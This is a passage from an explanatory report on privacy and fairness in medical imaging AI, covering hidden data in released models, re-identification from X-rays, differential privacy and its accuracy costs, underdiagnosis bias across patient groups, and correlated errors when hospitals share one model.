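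The organisation can add random noise to the model's parameters before releasing it, which destroys the simplest form of hidden data. An attacker who expects this can store the scans in a form that better resists noise, but far fewer fit. In one example, a file of about 626 MB could hold only four CT scans or 42 MRI scans. Adding enough noise to destroy those too would seriously damage the model.

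Li and colleagues instead recommend that the organisation briefly train the model further itself. Staff first check that the training code matches the stated purpose, then train the model until every parameter has changed, which should overwrite hidden data. If some parameters do not change, staff stop the export and investigate. The extra training should barely affect the model's accuracy, but it requires staff who understand the code, and the outside researcher loses control over the final version.

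### Why removing names is not enough

Before sharing scans for research, hospitals usually remove names, record numbers and other identifying details, but the anatomy remains. An X-ray shows the shape of the ribs, spine and heart, which differ between people and can stay recognisable for years. A network trained on pairs of X-rays can learn to judge whether two images show the same person. Dar and colleagues, who used the same type of network to find copies, note that researchers have already re-identified patients from X-rays in this way.

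To identify the patient in a scan, the attacker needs another image of the same person, labelled with their name, perhaps from a stolen archive. The attacker can then search a public research collection for the same chest and read the findings stored with it. If the network wrongly matched one in 1,000 pairs of strangers, a search of 65,000 patients would produce about 65 false matches as well as the true one. If the patient's sex and approximate age ruled out 95% of the false matches, about three would remain.

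The same search works on a scan that an attacker has reconstructed from a hospital's update or found among a generator's copies. Removing names and other identifying details can leave traces in text prompts, and *The Devil is in the Prompts* (2025) reports that these traces increase the risk that a generator of artificial chest X-rays will memorise its training data.

Coded records have a similar weakness. A diagnosis that appears only once in a dataset can identify a patient to anyone who knows they have it, and very old patients stand out because there are few of them.

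A hospital can restrict who may download its X-rays. It can also compare artificial scans with the real ones before releasing them, as Dar and colleagues recommend, and discard any that match too closely. Blurring the X-rays cannot solve the problem, because a diagnostic model relies on the same ribs, heart and lungs that identify the patient.

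## How well does differential privacy protect patients, and what does it cost?

Removing names or restricting access to a model lowers the risk of a leak, but nobody can say by how much. Differential privacy quantifies the risk by setting a mathematical limit, during training, on how much any one person's data can change the finished model. The limit holds whatever else an attacker knows and whatever attacks people invent later.

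Suppose a developer trains a model twice, once with a certain woman's mammogram and once without it. Private training includes random noise, so each run could produce many different models. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

Researchers call this ε the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means more privacy. It is unrelated to the ε that limits pixel changes in adversarial attacks. At ε = 1, no result is more than about 2.7 times as likely with the mammogram as without it, apart from a small allowance, δ. Developers usually set δ to no more than one divided by the number of records.

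Differential privacy limits only what a model reveals because a patient's record was in its training data. A model trained this way could still learn how a gene affects the right dose of warfarin, and an attacker could use that link to guess the genes of people who were never in the data.

### Training with noise

The usual method changes ordinary training in a few places:

1. Pick a random batch of records and compute the gradient for each record separately.
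2. Clip each gradient, which means shortening it if its length exceeds a bound C. If C is 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise, in proportion to C, to every number in the total.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the parameters.
5. Add the privacy cost of this step to a running total, and stop when the budget runs out.

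In a batch of 1,000 records, with C = 1 and noise that has a standard deviation of 1, if every record pushes a parameter the same way by 0.1, they add 100 to the total. The noise hardly matters at that size, so the model can learn what many patients have in common. One unusual record can add at most 1, which is no larger than typical noise.

Adding up the privacy loss from every training step would greatly overstate the total. With tighter accounting, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so four times as many steps lead to about twice the loss. Queries to the finished model add no further loss, because answering them doesn't use the patient records again. But training several versions on the same patients' records to find the best settings does leak more, as Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private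 Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*.

### What does a given ε mean for an attacker?

Let S be all the models that would lead an insurer to conclude that an applicant's record was in the training data. If the record was there, the probability of S is the attack's true-positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability of S is the false-positive rate. The definition then becomes

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

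The table applies this at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ignoring δ. The last column assumes that 1% of the applicants were in the training data.

| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate | Highest share of positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 17% |
| 5 | 15% | 60% |
| 8 | Almost 100% | 91% |

At ε = 1 the insurer can learn very little, but at ε = 8 the formula sets almost no limit on what the insurer can learn. These are upper bounds, and real attacks usually reveal less. Askari and Golnari's largest head had no formal protection, yet the attack on it recognised 12.4% of the training records at this false-positive rate, less than ε = 5 would permit.

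The maximum true-positive rates are also lower for the bell-curve noise that developers normally use. Under the conversion in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025), ε = 1 with a δ of 0.00001 allows a true-positive rate of about 0.24%. Extending the calculation to ε = 8 gives about 8%, if the whole training run behaves like a single addition of such noise. This is much lower than almost 100%, but still about 80 times the false-positive rate of 0.1%. The same limit applies to reconstruction. At ε = 1, an attack that would succeed 0.1% of the time without the model could succeed at most 0.24% of the time with it.

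### Weak guarantees that stopped reconstruction

Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, asked whether hospitals need such small privacy budgets. They trained models from scratch on three medical image collections and then attacked the training updates. The attacker was a dishonest server that chose the network and made each hospital send an update computed from a single image, so it could recover the image's pixels by division.

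The attack recovered the images when the model was trained without differential privacy. With differential privacy, it recovered none at a privacy budget (ε) of a billion, or a trillion for the radiology images, even though the formal limit is meaningless at budgets that large. Accuracy at these budgets was close to that of ordinary training. At an ε of 10¹⁵, however, the attack closely recovered 39% of the liver scans.

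| Task | No differential privacy | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | ε = 10⁹ (radiology images: 10¹²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying radiology images | 71.8% | 65.0% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Deciding which skin lesions need immediate treatment | 51.7% | 15.6% | 37.5% | 52.0% |
| Outlining the liver on CT | 91.6% | 42.8% | 74.7% | 91.2% |
| Outlining liver tumours on CT | 28.4% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 29.7% |

The first two rows give a correlation between predictions and true answers, where guessing scores zero. The last two give the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one.

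A rough calculation shows how so little noise can hide an image. If a clipped gradient of length 1 is spread evenly over the 50,176 pixels of a small scan, each pixel's share is about 0.0045. Noise of 0.02 is more than four times that, so the attacker can't read off any single pixel.

Membership inference is easier than reconstruction because the attacker already has the scan. They can calculate the pattern it would leave in an update and look for all 50,176 numbers at once. Measured along that pattern, the scan still contributes 1 and the noise only about 0.02. Noise that ruins a reconstruction can therefore still let the attacker tell, with near certainty, whether the scan was used in training.

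Ziller and colleagues accept that protection against membership inference needs smaller budgets, but they consider the attack of little practical relevance because few attackers would already have the record, though the insurer in the earlier example does. They also warn that future reconstruction attacks may be more effective and that their results do not justify arbitrarily large budgets. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) argues that the guarantees do not hold at large budgets and that developers must test the protection afterwards. Under both positions, developers can still use a very large budget as a precaution against reconstruction, with little loss of accuracy, provided nobody presents it as a guarantee.

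### One patient, many records

The privacy limits described so far apply to one record, but a patient may contribute dozens. If ε is 1 for each record, it can reach 10 for a patient with ten records, which makes e^ε about 22,000. Ziller and colleagues had to apply the limit to each image rather than each patient because their largest collection doesn't show which images belong to the same patient. *PrivMedChat* (2026), a system for training medical chatbots privately, also applies the limit to single training examples and leaves patient-level limits for future work.

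The choice matters in practice. Knolle and colleagues' audit of seven datasets found that, at ε = 1 per record, some patients were easier to identify than the single-record limit allows. A second study from the group, *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026), compared the two ways of counting and found a harm that occurs even without an attacker.

The researchers used four collections of heart recordings, chest X-rays and emergency records. For each collection, they trained 200 models on the past records of random halves of the patients, then tested them on the same patients' later records. For some later records, including the patient's past data in training changed a predicted probability by more than 70 percentage points, and some effects lasted over 25 years. Predictions shifted towards the patient's earlier state of health, so the models were more likely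 to miss a new disease. The simulation produced only a modest number of extra misses, even though the researchers designed it to include many new conditions.

When differential privacy protected each record separately at ε = 1, past data still changed the predictions for a substantial share of later heart recordings. When it protected all of a patient's records together, past data changed the predictions for at most two later recordings in one collection and none in the other, at every privacy budget (ε) from 1 to 1,000. But at ε = 1,000, tens of thousands of past recordings in the first collection still revealed that their patient had been in the training data. Membership inference can therefore remain possible at a budget a million times smaller than the ε of one billion that stopped reconstruction in tests by Ziller and colleagues.

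The researchers protected patients by keeping only the latest recording from each, which discarded about 70% of the data and probably made the loss of accuracy larger than necessary. A developer could instead clip all of a patient's gradients together or allow each patient a few records. Some records also belong to more than one person, as a birth record belongs to a mother and a child. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by selecting a subset of the data in which no person is linked to more than a set number of examples.

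### How much accuracy does privacy cost?

How much diagnostic performance a model loses under differential privacy depends heavily on what it learned before private training. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) trained and tested models on 591,884 chest X-rays from five collections. The table gives the average diagnostic AUC.

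| What the model had learned from | No differential privacy | ε up to 9 | ε up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random start) | 0.639 | 0.529 | 0.521 |
| Everyday photographs with labels | 0.846 | 0.726 | 0.668 |
| Web images without labels | 0.857 | 0.754 | 0.732 |
| Other chest X-rays | 0.871 | 0.830 | 0.821 |
| Other chest X-rays, with private training | 0.844 | 0.779 | 0.772 |

A model already trained on chest X-rays has less to learn from the noisy updates. With the best starting point, weakening the privacy guarantee by raising the budget from 1 to 9 improved performance by less than 0.01. At the strictest budget, that model's average sensitivity fell from 81.0% to 77.9% and its specificity from 78.1% to 72.1%.

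Those results rely on 153,255 X-rays from other patients, who got no protection. Protecting them too lowered performance by about another 0.05 (last row). The guarantees also apply to each X-ray separately, and protecting all of a patient's X-rays together would probably lower performance further.

Developers can reduce the loss by training fewer parameters, because differential privacy adds noise to each one they train. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained only small added components and the final layer of the network, the loss at the strictest privacy budget fell from 0.038 to 0.018 on one collection and from 0.055 to 0.025 on another.

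Chest X-rays are a favourable case. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, reviewed 74 studies and found severe losses at strict privacy budgets, particularly with complex or under-represented kinds of data. For example, a later version of the review, *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, reports that accuracy on skin images fell from 69.1% to 43% at ε = 3, and accuracy at recognising speech disorders fell from 99.1% to 88.3% at ε = 0.9. Losses are largest with small datasets because each patient makes up a larger share of the data, so hiding one takes relatively more noise.

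### Do small groups lose the most?

Differential privacy probably reduces accuracy more for patients who are unlike the majority. Their records often produce large gradients, which clipping shortens, and a small group has fewer records to outweigh the noise.

The medical evidence is mixed. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that, for models with the best starting weights, the strictest privacy budget lowered the AUC by 0.051 on average and by 0.059 in the worst-performing group. The gap between age groups widened from 0.039 to 0.044. It narrowed for models pretrained on labelled photographs, but only because their accuracy fell in every group. The gap was smallest for models that started from random weights, which were little better than guessing, so a developer who reports only the gap can make a useless model look fair.

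One large chest X-ray study in the review found that the performance lost to differential privacy depended on the difficulty of the diagnosis rather than the size of the patient group. In the speech study, some age groups lost much more performance than others. Few studies check for differences between groups, and Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues could not examine race because their data did not record it.

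One proposed remedy is to adjust the clipping bound during training, but this can backfire. Zhao and colleagues give the example of estimating an average when 60% of the values are 0 and 40% are 1, so the correct answer is 0.4. As the estimate approaches 0, the majority's gradients shrink and the method lowers the bound with them. Eventually every value's gradient has the same tiny size, so the more numerous 0s outweigh the 1s and the estimate ends at 0.

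Their solution is to set a minimum for the bound. On two sets of small images, one with a class made rare on purpose, the minimum raised accuracy on the worst class by more than 10 percentage points over the version without it, and by 5 over a fixed bound. They did not report tests on medical images.

Fair accuracy and fair privacy can also conflict. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* that the groups with the most influence on training leaked the most, so they limited those groups' influence more tightly. On face photographs, this cut the gap in leakage between groups from 1.19 to 0.74 points but lowered accuracy by about two points. Limiting a rare group's influence to protect its privacy may make its diagnoses less accurate.

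### What are the alternatives?

A model trained with federated learning can still reveal whose data it was trained on, but hospitals can combine federated learning with differential privacy. Each hospital can add noise to its own updates, which protects them from a dishonest server, or trust the server to add the noise. Adding noise at each hospital usually requires more noise in total.

Limiting the number of queries does little against membership inference, which may need only one query per patient. Rounding the output is not much better. In the earlier example, a model gave a probability of 88% if the patient's X-ray was in the training data and 73% if it wasn't. Rounded to the nearest ten, these become 90% and 70%, which are still easy to tell apart. Showing only "flagged" would hide the difference, but doctors would lose the probability too. None of these measures helps against someone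 who has the model's parameters.

A smaller head on a foundation model still leaks something, and it does nothing for the patients whose scans trained the foundation model.

Hospitals that share synthetic data can train the generator with differential privacy. Anything others build from its output then has the same guarantee. This protection lowers the quality of the data, and the review cites artificial heart MRI scans that became substantially worse at ε = 1. In a related method, several models, each trained on different patients, vote on the labels of public images. The hospital adds noise to the vote counts and trains a new model on the result. Some studies found this more accurate than adding noise to gradients at small privacy budgets, but it requires suitable public images and enough patients to divide among the models.

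A patient may also ask a developer to remove their records' influence from a trained model. Retraining without those records does this reliably, but it is expensive to repeat for every request and does not change copies that customers have already installed. Faster methods adjust the existing parameters, but the developer has to show that no trace of the records remains. Anyone who kept the old version could compare it with the new one and look for signs of the deleted patient. If the developer removed all names before training, it may not know which records to delete.

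### Are hospitals using any of this?

Ziller and colleagues wrote in 2024 that differential privacy was not widely used in medical AI, and suspected that fear of lower accuracy was one reason. The 74 studies in the review are experiments, so they provide little evidence of what hospitals have installed. More than a third of the studies that used methods other than noisy gradients left out essential details, such as ε, δ or how the researchers added up the privacy loss, and a hospital could not check a product described that way.

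Federated learning has at least reached pilots, such as the Swedish one, which the providers did not extend. Access controls are more common, but they mostly apply to data rather than models. For example, some of the X-ray collections that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used are open only to approved researchers. Their differentially private models have been tested only on stored images, and they say the models should be trialled in clinical use before any deployment.

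## Why does a diagnostic model miss more disease in some groups?

Differential privacy can lower accuracy more for small groups of patients, but diagnostic models often miss more disease in some groups even without it. Such a gap is usually unintentional, though an attacker can create one by mislabelling a group's scans.

Suppose the model detects 80% of cancers in one group, which makes up 15% of the women in the screening programme, and 90% of cancers in the other women. Suppose also that cancer is equally common in both groups.

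| | Women with cancer | Found | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller group | 90 | 72 | 18 | 80% |
| Everyone else | 510 | 459 | 51 | 90% |
| Total | 600 | 531 | 69 | 88.5% |

Overall sensitivity is only 1.5 percentage points below 90%, but the model is twice as likely to miss cancer in a woman from the smaller group as in one from the larger group. The gap could come from too few training scans of women in the smaller group, wrong labels, misleading features in the images, or a threshold that suits other women better. These causes can occur together and need different remedies.

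### Who chest X-ray models miss

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three American collections of chest X-rays, separately and combined, with a total of 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. They measured how often a model reported no disease on an X-ray whose label recorded one. In MIMIC-CXR, a Boston collection and the only one for which they had race and insurance data, this error was more common for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid. The rate was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women.

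The pattern was different at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where the models underdiagnosed men and patients over 80 most. The result for patients over 80 came from very few images, and the NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses it is studying.

In most cases, the groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that a model that was simply less accurate for a group would make more of both errors. They conclude that the models were selectively labeling these patients healthy.

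### Too few examples, or wrong labels

Training reduces the total error over all the images. If 15% of the images come from one group, a feature that matters only in that group has little effect on the total, so the model may never learn it.

A shortage of examples cannot explain every gap. Women supplied 48% of the Boston X-rays, and the models still underdiagnosed them. *Towards machine learning fairness in classifying multicategory causes of deaths* compared five types of model on 515 patients with bowel cancer and then on 589 with lung cancer. Most did worse on the largest groups.

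Balancing the data has also had disappointing results. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) pre-trained image encoders on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group. With these encoders, the typical gap in false alarm rates between racial groups was 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.9 for encoders pre-trained on the natural mix. But the balanced set was much smaller, and the final classifiers still learned from unbalanced data.

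Labels are harder to check. Software extracted most of the labels in these collections from radiologists' reports, so a patient whose disease the radiologist missed is labelled healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point to evidence that doctors underdiagnose chronic lung disease more often in Black patients than in white ones. They add that nobody had checked whether the labelling software works equally well for every group. An algorithm that selected patients for extra care had a related fault in that it used the past cost of patients' care as a measure of their need.

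Wrong labels can also hide the model's errors when developers test it. Suppose doctors found only 72 of the 90 cancers in the smaller group, and the model detects 65 of those 72 and none of the other 18. A test that uses the doctors' labels gives a sensitivity of 90%, but the true figure is 72%.

### Scanners, hospitals and race as shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that often appears alongside a disease in the training data without being a sign of it. Patients who are too ill to stand often have their X-ray taken in bed, from front to back instead of back to front. A model can learn to associate that view with disease and then miss disease in patients who were well enough to stand. If one racial group has more bedside X-rays than another, the model's error rates will differ between the two groups. Lotfinia and colleagues cite work by Lotter, who narrowed a racial gap in underdiagnosis by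 setting a separate threshold for each view. This method does not require knowing any patient's race.

A diagnostic model could use the patient's race as a shortcut. Radiologists generally cannot see race in a scan, but Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained models that could predict patients' self-reported race from scans (*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, 2022). When tested on data from other sources, the models had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT and 0.81 on mammograms.

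The researchers could not find out how the models did this. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave 0.65. One ninth of an X-ray was usually almost as informative as the whole image, so a developer cannot remove the signal by covering part of the picture. The models also worked on X-rays that the researchers had filtered until no anatomy was recognisable.

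The result may not hold for every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tested models on heart ultrasound videos. The models predicted age and sex accurately, including at other hospitals, but their predictions of race were less accurate, especially at other hospitals. The study concluded that the models were inferring race from other differences between the patient groups.

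### Does recognising race cause the gap?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, varying the diagnosis, demographic trait, training method and settings. They measured how easily a simple program could read patients' age, race or sex from each model's internal numbers. Models that encoded a trait more strongly also tended to have larger gaps in missed disease between groups. The correlation (where 1 is perfect) was 0.82 for age in models that judged whether an X-ray was clear, and 0.59 for sex in models that detected a collapsed lung.

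A correlation does not show that the models used this information, as the researchers acknowledge. The foundation models that Askari and Golnari tested strongly encoded patients' sex, yet on CheXpert they underdiagnosed men and women at nearly the same rate.

Removing the information about a trait is a better test of whether encoding it causes a gap. When Askari and Golnari did this with two foundation models, the age gap in underdiagnosis narrowed with both. The gap between Black and white patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 percentage points with one model, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out no change. With the other, it fell only from 10.6 to 9.6 points. The evidence that encoding a trait causes a gap is therefore fairly good for age and weak for race.

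### One threshold for different scores

A model can miss more disease in one group than in another even if it ranks patients equally well in both. Suppose the scores of healthy women and women with cancer follow two bell curves of the same width, and all scores in the smaller group are 0.44 standard deviations lower. The AUC is 0.98 in both groups because the gap between the two curves is the same. But with a single threshold for both groups, the model detects 90% of cancers in the larger group and 80% in the smaller one. It also falsely flags 5% of healthy women in the larger group and 1.9% in the smaller one.

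If tumours in the smaller group were harder to recognise, only the women with cancer would get lower scores. Sensitivity could again be 80%, but false alarms would stay at 5% and the AUC would fall to 0.96. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found more missed disease and fewer false alarms, which fits a shift in all the scores better than it fits harder-to-recognise disease.

Lotfinia and colleagues tested this explanation on 117 chest X-ray models, comparing racial groups within each of two hospitals. The AUC did not differ significantly between racial groups in any model, but the rate of false alarms did in 107 models at the Boston hospital and 54 at Stanford. In Boston, the typical gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 percentage points, about four of which could be due to chance. Among Boston patients under 40, the models typically found disease in 70% of white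 patients' X-rays that showed it, but in only 50% of Hispanic patients'. They raised false alarms on 28% of white patients' healthy X-rays and 13% of Hispanic patients'.

The test could have missed real differences in ranking, because an AUC gap in Boston typically had to exceed about 0.08 to count as significant. In the screening example, a gap of 0.02 doubled the number of missed cancers. Many models did rank patients less well in some age groups than in others.

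A demographic shortcut can produce a shift in scores. Suppose a disease is half as common in group A as in group B, and a scan's features imply even odds of disease, or a 50% probability, for a patient in group B. For a patient in group A, the same features should imply odds of one to two, or 33%. A model that recognises the patient's group can learn to make this adjustment. With a threshold of 40%, it would then flag the scan in group B and clear it in group A.

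### How much of the gap comes from the test?

Some reported gaps between groups partly reflect differences between hospitals. When Lotfinia and colleagues analysed hospitals separately, none of the 117 models had a significant racial gap in AUC. When they combined patients from several hospitals, 40 did, and the typical gap in false alarms rose to 21 percentage points. Age differences can also contribute to reported gaps. Most of the differences between insurance groups disappeared when the researchers compared patients of similar age.

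Repeated scans of the same patient can also make a chance difference between groups look significant. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled race labels among patients at random, so that any remaining difference was due to chance. A test that treated every X-ray as a separate person still found a significant difference in false alarms 52% of the time. A test that kept each patient's X-rays together found one 5% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

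*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a more even test, a set of 6,048 X-rays in which every combination of sex and age band has the same mix of seven findings. The set could not include pneumonia because only five cases were available in men over 80.

Testing a model on groups balanced for factors such as age helps to find the cause of a gap, but it does not show what happens to real patients. If the model misses more disease in one group because that group's patients are younger or less often have bedside X-rays, the patients whose disease is missed still go untreated. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues make a similar argument about groups in which a disease is rarer.

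### Do newer models have the same problem?

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a vision-language model called CheXzero with three radiologists on the same 666 X-rays. CheXzero matched or beat the radiologists at the three diagnoses shown in detail, but its gaps in missed disease between groups were larger than theirs. Vision-language models can learn from X-rays and their written reports without a separate set of disease labels. This might make them less biased, but it did not eliminate the gaps in CheXzero.

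In a Spanish image collection, the gap between men and women exceeded five percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. The gap between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40 exceeded 20 points for 45 of the 48. Some of these figures are imprecise. The largest gap between the sexes, 24 points, came from 102 images. If half were of women, chance alone could move that gap by nearly 20 points in either direction.

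A newer model's accuracy varied less between groups than that of human experts. *Bias-constrained multimodal intelligence for equitable and reliable clinical AI* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy varied by 1.2 percentage points between racial groups, compared with 2.7 to 2.9 for experts working without AI. Between age groups it varied by 5.7 points, compared with 11.8 to 14.4. These figures are averages over 26 diseases, and a model can be highly accurate on a rare disease while missing most cases of it.

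Models that read pathology slides also perform worse for some groups. Harvard Medical School describes a December 2025 study of four such models. According to ReachMD, a medical education site, the study covered 20 cancer types and found differences between groups in about 29% of the diagnostic comparisons. The models were worse at telling some lung cancers apart in African American patients and some breast cancers apart in younger patients. The researchers attributed much of this to under-representation, different rates of disease and subtle molecular differences between tumours.

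Researchers can test language models for bias by giving them the same written case and changing only the description of the patient. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes the largest such experiment in this report, in which nine models gave more than 1.7 million answers about 1,000 emergency cases, each presented with 32 different patient backgrounds. According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for others, and advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. They also sent patients described as Black or homeless to urgent care more often, so the bias did not always mean less care.

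A later study, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), found almost no difference by race or sex. It gave 56 pain cases to 17 models, some with several settings, and varied the patient's race and sex, which were either stated or hinted at through a name. None of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Pain ratings differed by less than one point out of ten between patients of different race or sex. The results for opioid choices were less certain, and in the first part of the study the researchers could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

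Answers differed far more between models than between patients. For a white man with the same pain, one model configuration chose the higher opioid dose in 6% of answers and another in 93%. Answers also varied within a single model, and one model changed its pain rating in 35% of pairs when the researchers repeated a question. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), one of ten models gave matching answers to repeated questions only 28% of the time. Auditors who do not measure this instability can mistake it for bias.

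The two large experiments tested different models on different decisions, so their results do not contradict each other. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found that Qwen, a Chinese model, suggested women needed less pain medication than men. Young and Matthews found no such difference in newer versions of Qwen.

### Which kind of fairness?

A developer could aim for equal sensitivity, equal rates of false alarms, or an equal chance that a flagged patient is really ill. When a disease is more common in one group than another, no imperfect model can achieve all three. If p is the share of a group with the disease and PPV is the share of flagged patients who have it,

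false-positive rate = sensitivity × p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Suppose 0.6% of women in one group have cancer and 0.3% in another, and the model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% in both. About 9.8% of flagged women in the first group have cancer, but only 5.1% in the second. For flagged women in both groups to have the same chance of cancer without a change in sensitivity, the false-positive rate in the second group would have to fall from 5% to 2.5%.

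The choice of error measure can change which group a model appears to serve worse. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that disease was more likely to be missed in young patients who had it than in older ones. But when the model found no disease, it was more likely to be right about a young patient, because fewer young patients were ill.

Calibration is another goal. A model is calibrated for a group if, for example, 30% of the group's patients to whom it gives a 30% probability of disease have the disease. In the 2024 tests by Yang and colleagues, models with smaller gaps between age groups in missed disease had larger gaps between them in calibration.

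Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues prioritized missed disease over false alarms because their models might be used to decide which patients see a doctor soonest. False alarms could matter more for a test that leads directly to surgery.

### Do the remedies help?

Changing the threshold is the quickest remedy because it needs no retraining. The table shows the effect of doing this in the screening example, using the same bell curves.

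| Change | Cancers missed, smaller group | Cancers missed, everyone else | Change in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 51 | – |
| Lower threshold for the smaller group, if all its scores are shifted | 9 | 51 | 470 more |
| Lower threshold for the smaller group, if its tumours are harder to recognise | 9 | 51 | 960 more |
| Higher threshold for everyone else | 18 | 102 | 2,660 fewer |

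The last row shows what critics call levelling down. Sensitivity is now equal, but the programme misses 51 more cancers and still misses the same 18 in the smaller group. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing equal error rates often lowers overall performance.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues describe practical problems with using separate thresholds for racial groups. The clinic has to know each patient's race, and people may describe their race differently at different times. A threshold for a small group, such as Hispanic women under 20, would be based on few cases, and each added trait multiplies the number of thresholds. Equalising both sensitivity and false alarms may also require deliberately making the model worse for one group. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining thresholds before retraining a model, but they did not test whether changing thresholds works.

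Developers can also retrain the model using reweighting or adversarial training. Reweighting makes errors on a neglected group count for more in the loss. Adversarial training adds a second network that predicts the patient's group from the model's internal numbers, and adjusts the model until those predictions fail. Yang and colleagues trained models to detect an enlarged heart. Without either method, the share of cases missed differed by about 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Both methods could nearly close that gap with a similar AUC. For judging whether an X-ray was clear, however, fairer models did worse on some other measures of accuracy.

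Results for other methods vary. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) reports that editing demographic signals out of the X-rays reduced the AUC gap between the sexes only from 0.031 to 0.026 and left the age gap unchanged. The Harvard pathology team had more success with FAIR-Path, which trains a model to rely less on demographic signals. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that FAIR-Path cut disparities by 88.5% in the best case.

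A model that is fair at one hospital may not be fair at another. Yang and colleagues compared gaps between groups in missed disease on the Boston X-rays with the same gaps on collections from elsewhere, for 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic trait. In five of them, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere. In another test, a model trained at Stanford missed disease equally often in men and women there, but on the Boston X-rays its miss rate rose by 3.9 percentage points in women and 0.8 in men.

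On average, choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information worked better at new hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap between groups at the original hospital. A hospital would still need to count missed cases by group among its own patients, which takes time. A clinic that screened 10,000 women would see about nine cancers in the smaller group, too few to tell a sensitivity of 80% from 90%.

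## How does one flawed model harm many patients at once?

Hospitals that use the same diagnostic model share its mistakes. Errors are correlated when sharing a model or its data causes them to fall on the same patients or at the same time. Correlation affects who suffers the errors and how many happen at once, but not the average number of errors.

### Second opinions and bad months

Suppose two clinics each miss 10% of cancers, and a woman with cancer goes to both. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss her cancer is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If both rely on the same model and give it the same scan, the second clinic repeats the first one's answer, and the chance is 10%. In general, it is

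p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the error rate and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the clinics' errors, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are identical. A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%.

The table applies this to the screening programme from the first section, with 600 cancers among 100,000 women. Two readers see every scan, and a flag from either leads to follow-up. Each reader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The correlation between the two readers' false alarms is the same as between their misses.

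| Correlation between the readers' errors | Cancers both miss | Healthy women at least one flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9,690 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 9,220 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 7,330 |
| 1 | 60 | 4,970 |

A second reader who always agrees with the first catches none of the cancers the first missed. Two independent readers miss a tenth as many cancers as two identical ones, but they raise almost twice as many false alarms.

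Errors can also cluster in time. Suppose a model reads scans from 1,000 sick patients a month and misses 10% of them on average. The standard deviation of the monthly number of misses is

√(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

where n is the number of patients and ρ is now the correlation between any two patients' errors in the same month. With independent errors, the hospital should expect 100 misses with a standard deviation of about 9.5. A correlation of only 0.1 leaves the average at 100 but raises the standard deviation to about 95. For example, the model might miss about 68 patients in nine months out of ten and 385 in the tenth, after a faulty update or a change of scanner.

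### An algorithm that mistook cost for need

The two best-documented cases of a flawed model in wide use involve risk scores calculated from patients' records. Neither case involves an image classifier, so they show how a fault spreads through hospitals but not how often image models have such faults.

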